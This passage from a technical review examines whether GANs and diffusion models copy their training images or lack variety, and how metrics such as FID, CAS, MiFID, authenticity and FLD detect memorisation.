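The newest comparison, by Majhi and Bagchi in 2026, also found that only diffusion models copied, but its GANs were small, which makes the result less conclusive. When Feng and colleagues trained BigGAN on 1,000 flower images, most of its samples were copies, and a diffusion model trained on a similar number of images may or may not copy more. Dataset size affects copying in both families. The news site The Decoder reported a study in which diffusion models copied less as their training sets grew.

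### Discouraging near-copies during training

Bai and colleagues proposed a way to reduce copying while the GAN trains, which they call *memorisation rejection*. It rests on an observation about BigGAN trained on CIFAR-10. Samples far from every training image tend to look bad, so getting closer improves them at first. Among the closest fifth of the samples, however, getting closer no longer made any visible difference to quality. Any further pull towards a training image only adds memorisation. Their procedure changes the generator's half of training:

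1. Draw a latent vector and generate an image.
2. Measure the image's distance to the nearest training image, using features from the Inception classifier.
3. If the distance is below a threshold $\tau$, discard the image and draw again.
4. Use only the images that pass to update the generator.

The discriminator still trains on all generated images, and the method discards nothing when sampling from the finished generator. A rejected image stops contributing updates to the generator rather than pushing it away from the training set, so Bai and colleagues compare the method to early stopping applied separately to each part of the distribution. Training takes about twice as long because every generated image needs a pass through the classifier and a search.

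They measured copying with $C_T$, Meehan and colleagues' nearest-neighbour statistic, averaged over four runs. Raising the threshold $\tau$ to 0.13 made $C_T$ less negative with almost no effect on FID. Higher thresholds worsened FID, but $C_T$ was still slightly negative at 0.16. They suggest starting with $\tau$ equal to the average distance between a training image and its nearest neighbour in the training set, which is 0.15 for CIFAR-10. The improvement also appeared when they measured distances with other classifiers, so the generator had not just learned to avoid training images in one feature space.

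They also found that differentiable augmentation, which reduces discriminator overfitting, did not stop the generator from copying training images. BigGAN with augmentation had the best FID of the three models they tried, but also the most negative $C_T$. If that is right, reducing discriminator overfitting does not necessarily prevent copying.

But $C_T$ is doubtful evidence of copying, since a better generator may concentrate its samples around typical images without copying any. The choice of held-out set is a second problem. Bai and colleagues used CIFAR10.1, a newer test set whose makers deliberately removed near-duplicates of the training images. Its images are therefore further from the training set than a random draw would be, which makes every generator look more like it is copying. The official test set contains near-duplicates of training images, which has the opposite effect,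 and it gave less negative values.

The feature space is also a concern. In the supplement to their study, Feng and colleagues used Inception features to find copies among samples from GANs trained on 1,000 flowers. A human judge rejected 60% of the matches for BigGAN and 94% for StyleGAN2 because the images weren't really alike. Memorisation rejection therefore discards many samples that resemble a training image only in general content. It does seem to move generators away from the training set with little loss of quality, but counting near-duplicates with and without it would be a much better test of whether it prevents copying.

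### What a test at full scale would need

Researchers have seen GANs copy training images at latent vectors fixed throughout training, and at fresh latent vectors when a large network was trained on a few thousand images or fewer. Models with reconstruction losses also memorised small training sets. Researchers have not seen copying in pure GANs trained on 26,000 faces or 70,000 bedrooms, but their searches could detect only widespread memorisation. For a GAN the size of BigGAN trained on all of ImageNet, the evidence consists of a page of nearest neighbours, a disputed $C_T$ result on three classes, and an extrapolation from seven points.

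A better test would set aside a random tenth of ImageNet, about 128,000 photographs, before training. The GAN would train on the rest and then generate a million images. The test would count how many of these nearly duplicate a held-out photograph and how many nearly duplicate one of 128,000 randomly chosen training photographs, then judge the difference by randomly relabelling photographs as training or held-out. If one sample in 10,000 were a copy, the million would contain about 100 copies. Roughly 11 of those would have their original among the chosen training photographs, which is about as many as the test needs to detect copying. The search should include mirrored and slightly shifted versions of each photograph, since plain pixel distance misses such copies.

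Repeating the count at several points in the run would also test Nagarajan and colleagues' theory, which predicts more copying as the generator trains on more latent vectors. Latent recovery would help too, with several restarts per image and a focus on the smallest errors instead of the median. The same code should also be tested on a BigGAN trained on 1,000 images, which ought to produce many copies. If the code found copies there but none in a million samples from the full model, with each sample compared against every training photograph, the full model's rate of near-exact copying would be below about three in a million.

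## Is poor performance on held-out data overfitting or missing variety?

A generator that copies none of its training images can still match held-out photographs poorly. It may have overfitted without copying, or it may fail to produce some kinds of photograph that were in its training set, which researchers call mode dropping. More data should help with overfitting, but may do little for a generator that already misses much of the variety in the data it has.

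### Training a classifier on generated images

Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, replaced every ImageNet training photograph with a generated image of the same class and trained a standard classifier (ResNet-50) on the generated images alone. The *Classification Accuracy Score* (CAS) is this classifier's accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 real validation photographs. If the generator has learned the true distribution, CAS should match the accuracy of the same classifier trained on the real photographs.

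The table compares BigGAN-deep, a deeper version of BigGAN, with VQ-VAE-2 and the hierarchical autoregressive model (HAM), which are trained by maximum likelihood or a bound on it. VQ-VAE-2 compresses images into codes and learns to generate new codes, while HAM generates an image piece by piece. Top-1 accuracy is the share of photographs for which the classifier's first guess is right, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right answer is among its five best guesses.

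| Classifier trained on | Pixels | Top-1 | Top-5 | FID of those images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 128 × 128 | 68.82% | 88.79% | 1.61 |
| BigGAN-deep | 128 × 128 | 40.64% | 64.44% | 4.22 |
| HAM | 128 × 128 | 54.05% | 77.33% | 46.05 |
| Real photographs | 256 × 256 | 73.09% | 91.47% | 2.47 |
| BigGAN-deep | 256 × 256 | 42.65% | 65.92% | 11.78 |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 256 × 256 | 54.83% | 77.59% | 38.05 |

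At 256 by 256 pixels, BigGAN-deep's top-1 accuracy fell by 30.4 percentage points, or 41.6% of its original value, and its top-5 accuracy fell by 25.6 points, or 27.9%. The abstract swaps the two relative falls, giving 27.9% for top-1 and 41.6% for top-5.

The losses were very uneven across classes. For balloon, paddlewheel, pencil sharpener and spatula, the classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images got every validation photograph wrong. On six classes, including red fox and strawberry, it did slightly better than a classifier trained on real images. VQ-VAE-2 had no class at zero accuracy and beat BigGAN-deep in 87.6% of classes. Its advantage doesn't extend to every likelihood model. On CIFAR-10, the autoregressive PixelCNN scored 64.02%, behind BigGAN at 71.87% and an older class-conditional GAN at 76.35%, while real images gave 92.58%.

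### What a low score rules out

Ravuri and Vinyals point out that a generator that memorises the whole training set would get the same CAS as real data, which is about 73%. BigGAN-deep's score of 42.65% is therefore good evidence that it was not reproducing all of ImageNet. The score doesn't rule out partial copying, because a generator that repeated a few memorised photographs per class would also produce a poor classifier. Such a generator would be both copying and missing variety.

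A high CAS is harder to interpret, because a perfect generator and one that memorised the training set would score the same. CAS can also be high for a bad generator. Ravuri and Vinyals describe one that produces real photographs part of the time and unrelated noise otherwise. The noise would not stop a classifier from learning the right labels for real images.

They concluded that the models of 2019 underfitted. The best support for this comes from their experiment with *truncation*, which redraws any latent value outside the range from −2τ to 2τ, so that a lower τ trades variety for quality. These are some of their results at 256 by 256 pixels:

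| Classifier trained on | IS | FID | Top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep, τ = 0.2 | 339 | 20.75 | 5.11% |
| BigGAN-deep, τ = 0.5 | 316 | 14.37 | 15.66% |
| BigGAN-deep, τ = 1.0 | 215 | 7.42 | 39.07% |
| BigGAN-deep, τ = 1.5 | 109 | 11.78 | 42.65% |
| BigGAN-deep, τ = 2.0 | 50 | 28.67 | 40.98% |
| VQ-VAE-2 reconstructions of real photographs | 204 | 8.69 | 69.90% |
| Real photographs | 332 | 2.47 | 73.09% |

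At τ = 0.2 the images had a higher Inception Score than real photographs, yet a classifier trained on them was right only 5% of the time. So a lack of variety is enough to make CAS very low. It is less clear whether it also explains the 30-point gap that remains at τ = 1.5, because those images were individually worse and the classifier may have learned from flaws that real photographs don't have. An earlier group had run the reverse test, training on real images and testing on generated ones, as a rough check on sample quality. Using both tests would help distinguish missing variety from flawed images.

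### How FID and CAS come apart

Ravuri and Vinyals found very little correlation between CAS and the usual scores. Across the truncation settings, top-1 accuracy had a correlation of 0.16 with FID and −0.86 with the Inception Score, so a better Inception Score went with a worse classifier.

The correlation between FID and CAS depends heavily on one setting. Recalculated from all eight published settings, it is −0.16, which has the desired sign because a lower FID is better. Without the widest setting, τ = 2, it is about −0.88. Within BigGAN-deep, then, FID tracked CAS quite well until the latent vectors were allowed to vary very widely.

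Comparing different types of model casts much more doubt on FID. VQ-VAE-2's FID was more than three times worse than BigGAN-deep's, but a classifier trained on VQ-VAE-2's images performed better. The reconstructions look almost identical to the original photographs, and training on them lowered the classifier's accuracy by about three points, yet BigGAN-deep at τ = 1 had a better FID than they did. FID therefore cannot settle whether BigGAN-deep is missing part of the distribution.

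### Adding generated images to real ones

An earlier workshop paper, *Seeing Is Not Necessarily Believing* (Ravuri and Vinyals, 2019), reported that training only on BigGAN images raised a classifier's top-1 error by 120% and its top-5 error by 384%. These are again relative changes, and they agree with the later results. The top-5 error of 34.08% for BigGAN-deep is 385% above the 7.03% error of the real-data classifier in the later augmentation experiment.

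That experiment added generated images amounting to 25%, 50% or 100% of the ImageNet training set. Images from BigGAN-deep at the lowest truncation settings raised top-5 accuracy by about 0.2%. Every other addition, including images from VQ-VAE-2, made the classifier worse.

The drop in accuracy is some evidence against widespread copying, because exact copies of training photographs would have done little harm. Images that lower the accuracy must differ from the training photographs in a way that misleads the classifier.

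Later generators did much better. A cascaded diffusion model, which builds an image at low resolution and then enlarges it, reached a top-1 CAS of 63.02%. Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, fine-tuned the text-to-image model Imagen on ImageNet and reached 64.96% with images at 256 by 256 pixels and 69.24% with images generated at 1,024 by 1,024 and then shrunk. Adding 1.2 million of their images to the real ones raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.39% to 78.17%, but with 12 million images in total, accuracy fell to 73.70%, lower than with real images alone.

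Two features of the experiment favour the generator. Imagen had already trained on a large outside collection, which supplied some of the new variety, and Azizi and colleagues chose one of its sampling settings partly by its CAS on the same validation photographs. They also found that FID and CAS were highly correlated while tuning their model, which fits the pattern within BigGAN-deep. *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that, on CIFAR-10, images generated by diffusion models also fall short as a replacement for real ones but help when added to them.

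CAS is less informative about memorisation at higher scores. A score of 43% rules out wholesale replay of the training set, but at 69% replay is harder to exclude on the score alone, and a researcher would need a separate test for copying.

### Counting duplicates

Missing variety can also be measured directly. Arora and Zhang did this in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* with a test based on the birthday problem:

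1. Generate a batch of $s$ images.
2. Use an automatic measure of similarity to pick out the 20 closest pairs.
3. Have a person check whether any pair is a near-duplicate.
4. Repeat with new batches to find the size at which half of them contain a duplicate.

If a generator can produce $N$ different images, all equally likely, the chance that a batch has no duplicate is about $e^{-s^2/(2N)}$. Setting this to one half gives

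$$N \approx \frac{s^2}{2\ln 2}$$

For batches of 400, this gives the estimate of 115,000 images mentioned earlier, both for DCGAN, a small GAN design, and for a mixture of three DCGANs. All were trained on CelebA, which has more than 200,000 faces. With 640 faces, the chance of a duplicate rose from one half to 90%, which implies about 89,000 images, so the two estimates agree fairly well. A third GAN, whose training also includes a network that maps images back to latent vectors, needed a batch of 1,000 for an even chance of a duplicate, which implies about 720,000 images. Arora and Zhang used the rougher estimate $s^2$, which gives 160,000 for batches of 400 and a million for batches of 1,000.

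On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, they tested a Stacked GAN one class at a time. It was the best model on that dataset by Inception Score at the time. The last column applies the formula above.

| Classes | Batch size with a 50% chance of a duplicate | Implied number of images |
|---|---|---|
| Automobile, frog | 50 | 1,800 |
| Cat, truck | 100 | 7,200 |
| Horse | 200 | 29,000 |
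| Dog | 300 | 65,000 |
| Aeroplane, bird, deer, ship | 500 | 180,000 |

By this estimate, the generator had less variety than its training set in only two classes. But the estimate assumes that all images are equally likely. Suppose a generator produced one particular car 10% of the time and an endless variety of cars otherwise. A batch of 17 would contain the repeated car at least twice about half the time, so the formula would estimate a total of roughly 200 cars. Arora and Zhang reply that such unevenness is itself a failure of training. That is fair, but it is a different failure from being able to produce only 200 cars.

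Arora and Zhang also compared the duplicates with their nearest training images and found them clearly different. This is evidence that the generator lacked variety without copying the training set. They inspected only a few pairs, so this doesn't rule out copies elsewhere in the output.

The CelebA result was reported without a control that runs real photographs through the same procedure, so it is hard to tell how much of the repetition came from the GAN and how much from the dataset. CelebA contains about 11,000 people, so a batch of 400 real photographs has 79,800 pairs and should include about seven that show the same person, though these would normally be different photographs that a strict judge would not call duplicates.

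### Why a discriminator can overlook missing variety

*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* gives a theoretical reason to expect missing variety. It proves that a discriminator with $P$ weights cannot detect that a generator only outputs images from a fixed store, if the store is large enough. The theorem uses the set $F$ of all discriminators of one design, with scores between 0 and 1, and the distance $d_F$ between two distributions, which is the largest difference in average score that any discriminator in $F$ gives them.

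Let $\mu$ be the true distribution and $\hat\mu$ a store of $m$ images drawn from it. The theorem states that if

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{c\,P\,\log(LP/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

then $d_F(\mu,\hat\mu)\le\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-e^{-P}$. Here $c$ is a constant and $L$ limits how fast a score can change as the weights change.

The proof starts with a single fixed discriminator. The probability that its average score over $m$ random images is off by more than $\varepsilon$ shrinks exponentially in $m\varepsilon^2$. The set $F$ is infinite, but discriminators with almost the same weights give almost the same scores, so it is enough to check a finite number of them, about $e^{P\log(LP/\varepsilon)}$. Once $m\varepsilon^2$ is large compared with $P\log(LP/\varepsilon)$, the average scores are very likely to be accurate for every discriminator in $F$ at once. None can then separate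 the $m$ images from the true distribution by more than $\varepsilon$, so a generator that produces only those images can fool them all. The images need not come from the training set.

The same work also covers discriminators with no limit on their weights, which risk rewarding memorisation rather than missing variety as weak discriminators do. Under the Wasserstein distance, a generator that has stored its training images looks nearly perfect in training, even though its true distance from the source distribution remains large.

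BigGAN's discriminator has 88 million weights. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, and leaving out the constant and the logarithm, the theorem concerns sets of 8.8 billion stored images, thousands of times more than ImageNet has. It therefore gives no reason to expect BigGAN to have less variety than its training set. The discriminator's training scores did not carry over to new photographs, and the theorem does not guarantee that they would.

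The theorem shows that a low-variety generator can satisfy a limited discriminator, but not whether training finds one. Arora and Zhang tested this by training DCGANs whose discriminators had between 16 and 128 channels in the first layer. The estimated number of different images grew almost in proportion to discriminator size before levelling off. Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018) respond to the theory in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, arguing that discriminators designed for a particular family of generators can in principle reduce the problem.

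### Fresh discriminators on three datasets

Arora and Zhang varied the discriminator's size and counted duplicates. Adlam and colleagues also varied its size, but they looked for underfitting and overfitting with discriminators that had played no part in training the generator. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of picture in 100 classes) and CelebA. They split each training set in half, trained the GAN on one half and kept the other, then compared three kinds of network:

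- The *original discriminator* trained with the generator in the usual way.
- An *auxiliary discriminator* trained alongside it on the same images, from a different random start, but its gradient never reached the generator.
- An *independent critic* trained from scratch once the generator was finished, using either half of the real images and an equal number of generated ones.

Each network estimates how far the generated images are from the real ones. No trained network's estimate can exceed the true maximum, so if one network gives a smaller estimate than another of the same design, it is further from that maximum. The original discriminators gave much smaller estimates than the auxiliary ones, so Adlam and colleagues concluded that the original discriminators were underfitting.

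The two discriminators had the same design and training images, so capacity alone can't explain the difference. The generator had trained against only one of them. When that discriminator was narrow, the generator drove its loss against it to zero but got no closer to the real images, as measured by the auxiliary discriminator. Adlam and colleagues suggest this could count as a type of overfitting, though to the discriminator rather than to the training images.

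Adlam and colleagues found that generators trained against wider discriminators scored better on auxiliary discriminators, independent critics and FID, so poor generators were associated with underfitting discriminators. This agrees with Arora and Zhang's finding on variety, although Adlam and colleagues did not count duplicates.

To look for overfitting in the generator, they compared the distances that the independent critics measured to the two halves of the training set. On CIFAR-10 there was little difference. With the narrowest critics the unused half was further away, as overfitting would predict, but this didn't happen with 64-channel critics. FID was also nearly the same against training and test images.

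They describe this as an absence of overfitting in large generators, but the generator was large only relative to the discriminator. It was a small DCGAN design of the same size in every run, and it had limited opportunity to memorise. Over 500,000 steps with batches of 64, it processed 32 million latent vectors, or 1,280 for each of the 25,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The toy experiments of Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that memorisation takes about 5,000 per image. The result is reasonable evidence that small GANs on CIFAR-10 do not overfit, but it is weak evidence about a model of BigGAN's size.

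### Reconciling the gap with the absence of overfitting

Gulrajani and colleagues, by contrast, reported overfitting in a GAN with 18 million weights. But the GAN's distance from held-out images kept falling, so by Adlam and colleagues' definition it had a generalisation gap without overfitting. The two findings are therefore compatible.

The two groups also agree on the facts for CIFAR-10, where Gulrajani and colleagues' GAN had almost no gap. The gap appeared when they trained a larger GAN on 50,000 small ImageNet photographs. The size of the network, the variety of the photographs or the length of training could each have caused it, and neither group varied them separately. Adlam and colleagues' critics may also have been less sensitive, because they used only as many generated images as there were real images in one half, while Gulrajani and colleagues' critic processed 25 million.

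Adlam and colleagues' definition is more useful for deciding when to stop training, while the gap between training and held-out performance is more useful for finding out whether the generator depends on particular photographs.

The gap between training and held-out performance doesn't measure how far the generator is from the true distribution, since a generator could miss half the classes with no gap or cover all of them with a large one. To tell how much of a poor held-out result comes from overfitting, one also needs the generator's result on its training images. Ravuri and Vinyals tested their classifiers only on validation photographs, so there is no training-set result to compare with BigGAN-deep's CAS.

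### An experiment that would separate them

Yazici and colleagues came close to measuring both failures at once by computing distances in two directions. A small distance from a generated image to its nearest training image indicates copying, and a large distance from a training image to its nearest generated image indicates missing variety. On CIFAR-10, both distances rose as the batches shrank. At a batch size of 50, the second distance averaged 29.5 on the scale of 0 to 255, and 50.9 for the worst-covered 5% of training images.

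Even a perfect generator would show an increase in the second distance, which they interpret as missing variety, because fresh photographs are not close to any particular training image. The measurement needs held-out photographs as a baseline. *Coreset-Induced Conditional Velocity Flow Matching* (2026) describes such a design for another type of generator, tested on MNIST digits. If generated images are closer to training images than to test images, the generator has memorised training images. If generated images have close neighbours in the test set but many test images have no close generated neighbour, the generator has dropped part of the distribution.

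*Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained two diffusion models on sets of CelebA faces with no images in common. With large sets, the models produced almost identical pictures from the same latent vector, but with small sets each model reproduced its own training faces. Researchers could also train two GANs on separate halves of a dataset, but comparing their outputs for the same latent vector wouldn't work, because two GANs can map that vector to quite different pictures and still generate the same distribution.

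The experiment would split ImageNet's training photographs at random into halves A and B, and train one BigGAN on each. For the GAN trained on A, researchers would train a classifier on its samples and test it on both halves. They would train a second classifier directly on the real photographs in A, test it in the same way, and compute

$$R=\frac{a_{\text{gen}}(A)-a_{\text{gen}}(B)}{a_{\text{real}}(A)-a_{\text{real}}(B)}$$

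where $a(\cdot)$ is a classifier's accuracy on each half, for the generated and the real training images respectively. A generator that replayed A would have an $R$ of about 1. A generator that had learned only what the two halves have in common would have an $R$ of about 0, however much of the variety it missed. The GAN trained on B provides a check, because its advantage should favour B.

| Result for the GAN trained on A | Missing variety | Overfitting to A |
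|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on A and on B | Equally low | Higher on A |
| Classes with the lowest accuracy | Mostly the same for both GANs | May differ between the GANs |
| Distance from generated images to A and to B | Equal | Shorter to A |
| Held-out photographs without a close generated neighbour | More than with real images in place of generated ones | May also be more, so this row alone does not decide |
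| Effect of doubling the training images | Little change | The difference between A and B shrinks |

Training the GANs would be the expensive part. Ravuri and Vinyals estimate that one CAS measurement costs about $15 and takes about ten hours on rented hardware.

$R$ would be least reliable for a generator that copied only a few photographs per class. A classifier trained on its samples would have low accuracy on both halves and only a small advantage on A, so $R$ could be close to 0 even if every sample were a copy. The near-duplicate count with relabelling, computed on the same samples, would detect that case.

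## Can the scores be repaired?

A separate test for copying helps only if people run it. Researchers working on image generators mostly compete on FID, so several groups have tried to build a penalty for memorisation into the score itself. Bai, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *On Training Sample Memorization*, tried this in a public competition where prize money gave people a reason to cheat.

### A competition on FID

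The competition ran for two months on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Entrants received 20,579 ImageNet photographs of dogs and had to submit 10,000 generated dog images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each submission could run for up to nine hours on one graphics processor, without internet access or weights saved from earlier runs. The five best teams won $2,000 each. In total, 924 teams made more than 11,000 submissions.

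The organisers read the code behind the 1,000 top-ranked submissions and found several ways of copying. Some entrants cropped or blended training photographs, or added noise to them. Others trained a network to output a particular training photograph for each of many fixed inputs. Others passed the photographs through an autoencoder and submitted the reconstructions, which differed just enough from the originals to help avoid a penalty.

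The most elaborate method looked like a GAN. Its users trained the discriminator on real photographs alone until it had memorised them. Then they froze it and trained the generator against it, with a separate fixed input for each photograph. These "memorisation GANs" reached the top tier by FID, and the organisers banned them after a long debate. So a discriminator that has only memorised can lead a generator to copy, at least with fixed inputs. BigGAN had neither fixed inputs nor a frozen discriminator, so this doesn't settle whether its discriminator's memorisation was harmful.

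### Penalising closeness to the training set

The organisers had expected copying, so they ranked entrants by a *memorisation-informed FID* (MiFID). It starts from the average distance between a generated image and its closest training image:

$$s = \frac{1}{|S_g|}\sum_{x \in S_g}\; \min_{t \in S_t}\left(1 - \frac{|\langle x, t\rangle|}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}\right)$$

Here $S_g$ and $S_t$ hold the features of the generated and training images, and the fraction is the cosine similarity of two feature lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The score is then

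$$\mathrm{MiFID} = m_\tau \cdot \mathrm{FID}, \qquad m_\tau = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{s+\epsilon} & \text{if } s < \tau \\[4pt] 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a very small number and $\tau$ is a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\tau$ is 0.25 and two entries both have an FID of 20. If the first has $s = 0.20$, its FID is multiplied by five and becomes 100. If the second has $s = 0.26$, it keeps its 20. An entrant who copies can therefore escape the penalty entirely by altering the copies until $s$ is just above the threshold. Rare copying escapes too, because $s$ is an average.

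The organisers set $\tau$ after submissions had closed, using a sample of entries that they had roughly labelled as copying or not. They chose the feature network for the final ranking in a similar way, replacing the public leaderboard's Inception with NASNet, another ImageNet classifier, because it separated the two groups better. The final ranking also added dog photographs from outside the training set to the reference images. Copying entries still had extremely good FIDs on both leaderboards, so changing the network and adding photographs was not enough without the penalty.

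The penalty cut the time needed to check the entries to about a fifth. The entries still had to be checked, because some legitimate entries fell below the threshold and some that copied stayed above it. Researchers comparing their own models have no entries labelled as cheating from which to set $\tau$, and Bai and colleagues recommend MiFID as a tool for competitions rather than a replacement for FID.

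The reported changes in rank come from swapping the feature network, not from the penalty. Among the 500 best legitimate entries, the average entry moved 94.7 places between the Inception and NASNet rankings, and only one entry was in the top five of both. The two sets of FIDs had a rank correlation of 0.94 over all 1,675 final entries, but that agreement may not be close enough to settle records, which new models often claim on an improvement of less than 5%.

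They also argue that legitimate models with a better FID memorise more, because FID and $s$ correlated above 0.95. That conclusion is too strong, because better generated dogs also lie closer to real dogs the generator never trained on, the same problem that undermines $Z_U$. Also measuring $s$ for held-out dogs would help to distinguish memorisation from better image quality.

### A verdict on each image

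Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2021), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, judge every generated image separately. For a generated image $g$, they find the closest training image $t^*$ and then the training image closest to $t^*$. They call $g$ unauthentic if

$$d(g, t^*) \;\le\; \min_{t \ne t^*} d(t, t^*)$$

that is, if $g$ is at least as close to $t^*$ as any other training image is. If $g$ lies 4 units from $t^*$ and the nearest training neighbour of $t^*$ lies 6 units away, $g$ is unauthentic. If that neighbour lies 3 units away, $g$ is authentic. The *authenticity score* is the share of generated images that pass.

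The authenticity score needs no held-out set, and a user can discard suspicious samples one by one. In a 2020 contest to generate intensive-care records, the winning entry only added noise to real patients' records. It did well on measures of realism and variety but had one of the lowest authenticity scores among the 16 entries.

The weakness is that a generator can fail the test without copying anything. Take training points scattered at random along a line, with $\lambda$ points per unit of length on average, and a perfect generator that draws fresh points in the same way. Let $r$ be the distance from a fresh point to its closest training point. The fresh point fails if that training point has no other training point within $r$. One side of it is already known to be empty, so only one further stretch of length $r$ has to be empty as well, which has probability $e^{-\lambda r}$. Averaging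 over $r$ gives

$$\int_0^\infty 2\lambda e^{-2\lambda r}\, e^{-\lambda r}\, dr = \frac{2}{3}$$

So a perfect generator has an authenticity of only one third here. The share of its samples that fail drops towards one half as the number of dimensions grows. This share doesn't depend on $\lambda$, so a larger training set doesn't help, although Alaa and colleagues assume that authentic samples rarely fail when the training set is large. They take a score of 0.4 on patient data to mean that 60% of patients may have had personal information exposed, but a generator that copied nobody might score little better. The score needs a baseline, which one could get by running held-out images through the same rule.

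### Likelihood on held-out images

Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Likelihood Divergence*, use held-out images from the start. Their score, FLD, turns the generated images into a probability distribution and measures how well it predicts images that the generator never trained on:

1. Convert all images to features with a fixed network.
2. Centre a Gaussian distribution on each generated image and average them all.
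3. Set the width of each one so that together they give the *training* images the highest possible probability.
4. Compute the probability that the result gives to the *held-out* images.

In symbols, with $m$ generated images $g_j$, features $\phi$ of dimension $d$, and widths $\sigma_j$,

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathcal{N}\big(\phi(x)\,;\,\phi(g_j),\,\sigma_j^2 I\big), \qquad \mathrm{FLD} = -\frac{100}{d}\log p(\text{held-out}) - C$$

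Lower is better, and the constant $C$ is chosen so that a perfect generator scores about zero.

The third step penalises copying. If a generated image almost coincides with a training image, the fit can give that training image a very high probability by making the width tiny. Jiralerspong and colleagues prove that the width shrinks at least in proportion to the distance between the two images. In one dimension, a copy at a distance of 0.01 would get a width of about 0.01. A held-out image one unit away is then 100 widths from the centre, where the probability is $e^{-5000}$ times its value at the centre. The copy therefore contributes almost nothing to predicting held-out images.

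They tested this by replacing more and more of a set of good CIFAR-10 samples with training images, sometimes blurred, cropped or otherwise altered. The difference between FLD on training and test images responded to copying under every alteration. $C_T$ missed the copies with the largest alterations and detected the others only when copies made up a sizeable share of the samples. Authenticity moved in the right direction but didn't flag any of the sets as overfitted.

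A sharp generator that copies a few training images can still get a better FLD score than a blurrier one that copies none. In the FLD experiments, poor image quality hurt the score most, followed by lack of variety and then copying, except when every sample was a copy. The FLD paper defends this order on the grounds that a model that sometimes copies is still useful.

Individual copies can still be found by checking the samples with very narrow widths, which are the suspected copies. For StyleGAN-XL, a large GAN trained on CIFAR-10, near-copies appeared even one per cent of the way down the ranking. Some of the copies across the models were of a single car that occurs several times in the training set. This adds modestly to the evidence on GANs, because earlier searches in pure GANs could detect only widespread memorisation.

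### Changing the feature network

All these scores compare features, so the choice of network might matter as much as the formula. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) compared the scores with human judgement. More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 responses, each judging whether a single image was real or generated. The generated images came from 41 generators trained on four datasets. No existing score closely matched the human results. People found diffusion models more realistic than GANs on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and bedrooms, and about equal to GANs on faces, yet GANs often had the better FID. Replacing Inception with DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, removed most of the disagreement.

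Changing the features used to compute the score can have a large effect on particular GANs. On faces, Projected GAN has a better FID than a latent diffusion model (4.27 against 8.00), but a worse score with DINOv2 features (340 against 162).

A better network does not solve the memorisation problem, though. When Jiralerspong and colleagues computed the Fréchet distance to CIFAR-10's test images with DINOv2 features, a model that only returned training images still beat the best generators. Evidence of overfitting also depends on the network. They define a gap as FLD on the training images minus FLD on the test images, and treat a negative value as overfitting:

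| Model on CIFAR-10 | Gap with DINOv2 | Gap with Inception |
|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | −0.05 | +0.14 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| StyleGAN-XL | −0.23 | +0.13 |
| PFGM++ (related to diffusion models) | −0.35 | +0.06 |

Three of the four models count as overfit when the score uses one network but not when it uses the other. Small negative values are also hard to interpret, because the widths were fitted to the training images and should favour them slightly even if the generator is perfect. Stein and colleagues similarly found that none of the tools available in 2023 could separate memorisation from underfitting or a loss of variety.

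### A better FID than real photographs

A more visible problem with FID by 2026 was that many generators got lower (better) scores than real photographs. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports an FID of 1.68 for ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, measured against the training set. Many recent generators score below 1.5, and the paper's own reached 0.72, although people could still tell generated images from photographs.

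This is possible because the reference is the training set, which shaped the generators but not the validation photographs. The leak in the Inception Score suggests that Inception also responds differently to those training photographs, and a generator can learn to produce images that get the same response. The means and covariances of Inception's 2,048 features come to about 2.1 million numbers, and images can match all of them and still contain flaws that Inception does not detect.

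Yang and colleagues exploited this deliberately by using the distance as a training loss. FID is differentiable, but a reliable estimate takes tens of thousands of images, far more than a computer can push gradients through at every step. They therefore keep running averages over many batches and send gradients only through the current batch of 1,024:

$$\mu_t = \beta\mu_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\mu_{\text{batch}}, \qquad M_t = \beta M_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,M_{\text{batch}}, \qquad \Sigma_t = M_t - \mu_t\mu_t^\top$$

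Here $\mu$ is the mean of the generated images' features, $M$ is the average of the features' pairwise products, and $\Sigma$ is the resulting covariance. With $\beta = 0.999$, the averages cover roughly the last thousand batches, or a million images.

They applied this to pMF, a generator that, like a GAN, makes an image in one pass. The smallest version's FID fell from 3.31 to 0.81 in 50 passes through the data. Using the current batch alone worsened FID to 3.84. During this extra training, the generator receives only the mean and covariance of the real images' features, not the images themselves. It can therefore beat real photographs on FID by fitting these statistics directly, without storing any photographs.

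To show what FID hides, they divide the generator's distance by that of the validation photographs, in the features of each network $\phi_i$, and average over $K$ networks:

$$\mathrm{FDr}^K = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{\mathrm{FD}_{\phi_i}(\text{generated},\,\text{training})}{\mathrm{FD}_{\phi_i}(\text{validation},\,\text{training})}$$

The table gives the ratios for the largest pMF model before and after training on three of the six networks at once. Real validation photographs have a ratio of exactly 1.

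| Feature network | Part of the training loss? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | Yes | 1.37 | 0.46 |
| MAE | Yes | 6.25 | 0.35 |
| SigLIP2 | Yes | 15.33 | 2.46 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | No | 1.15 | 0.57 |
| DINOv2 | No | 5.43 | 1.74 |
| CLIP | No | 11.68 | 5.77 |
| Average of all six | | 6.87 | 1.89 |

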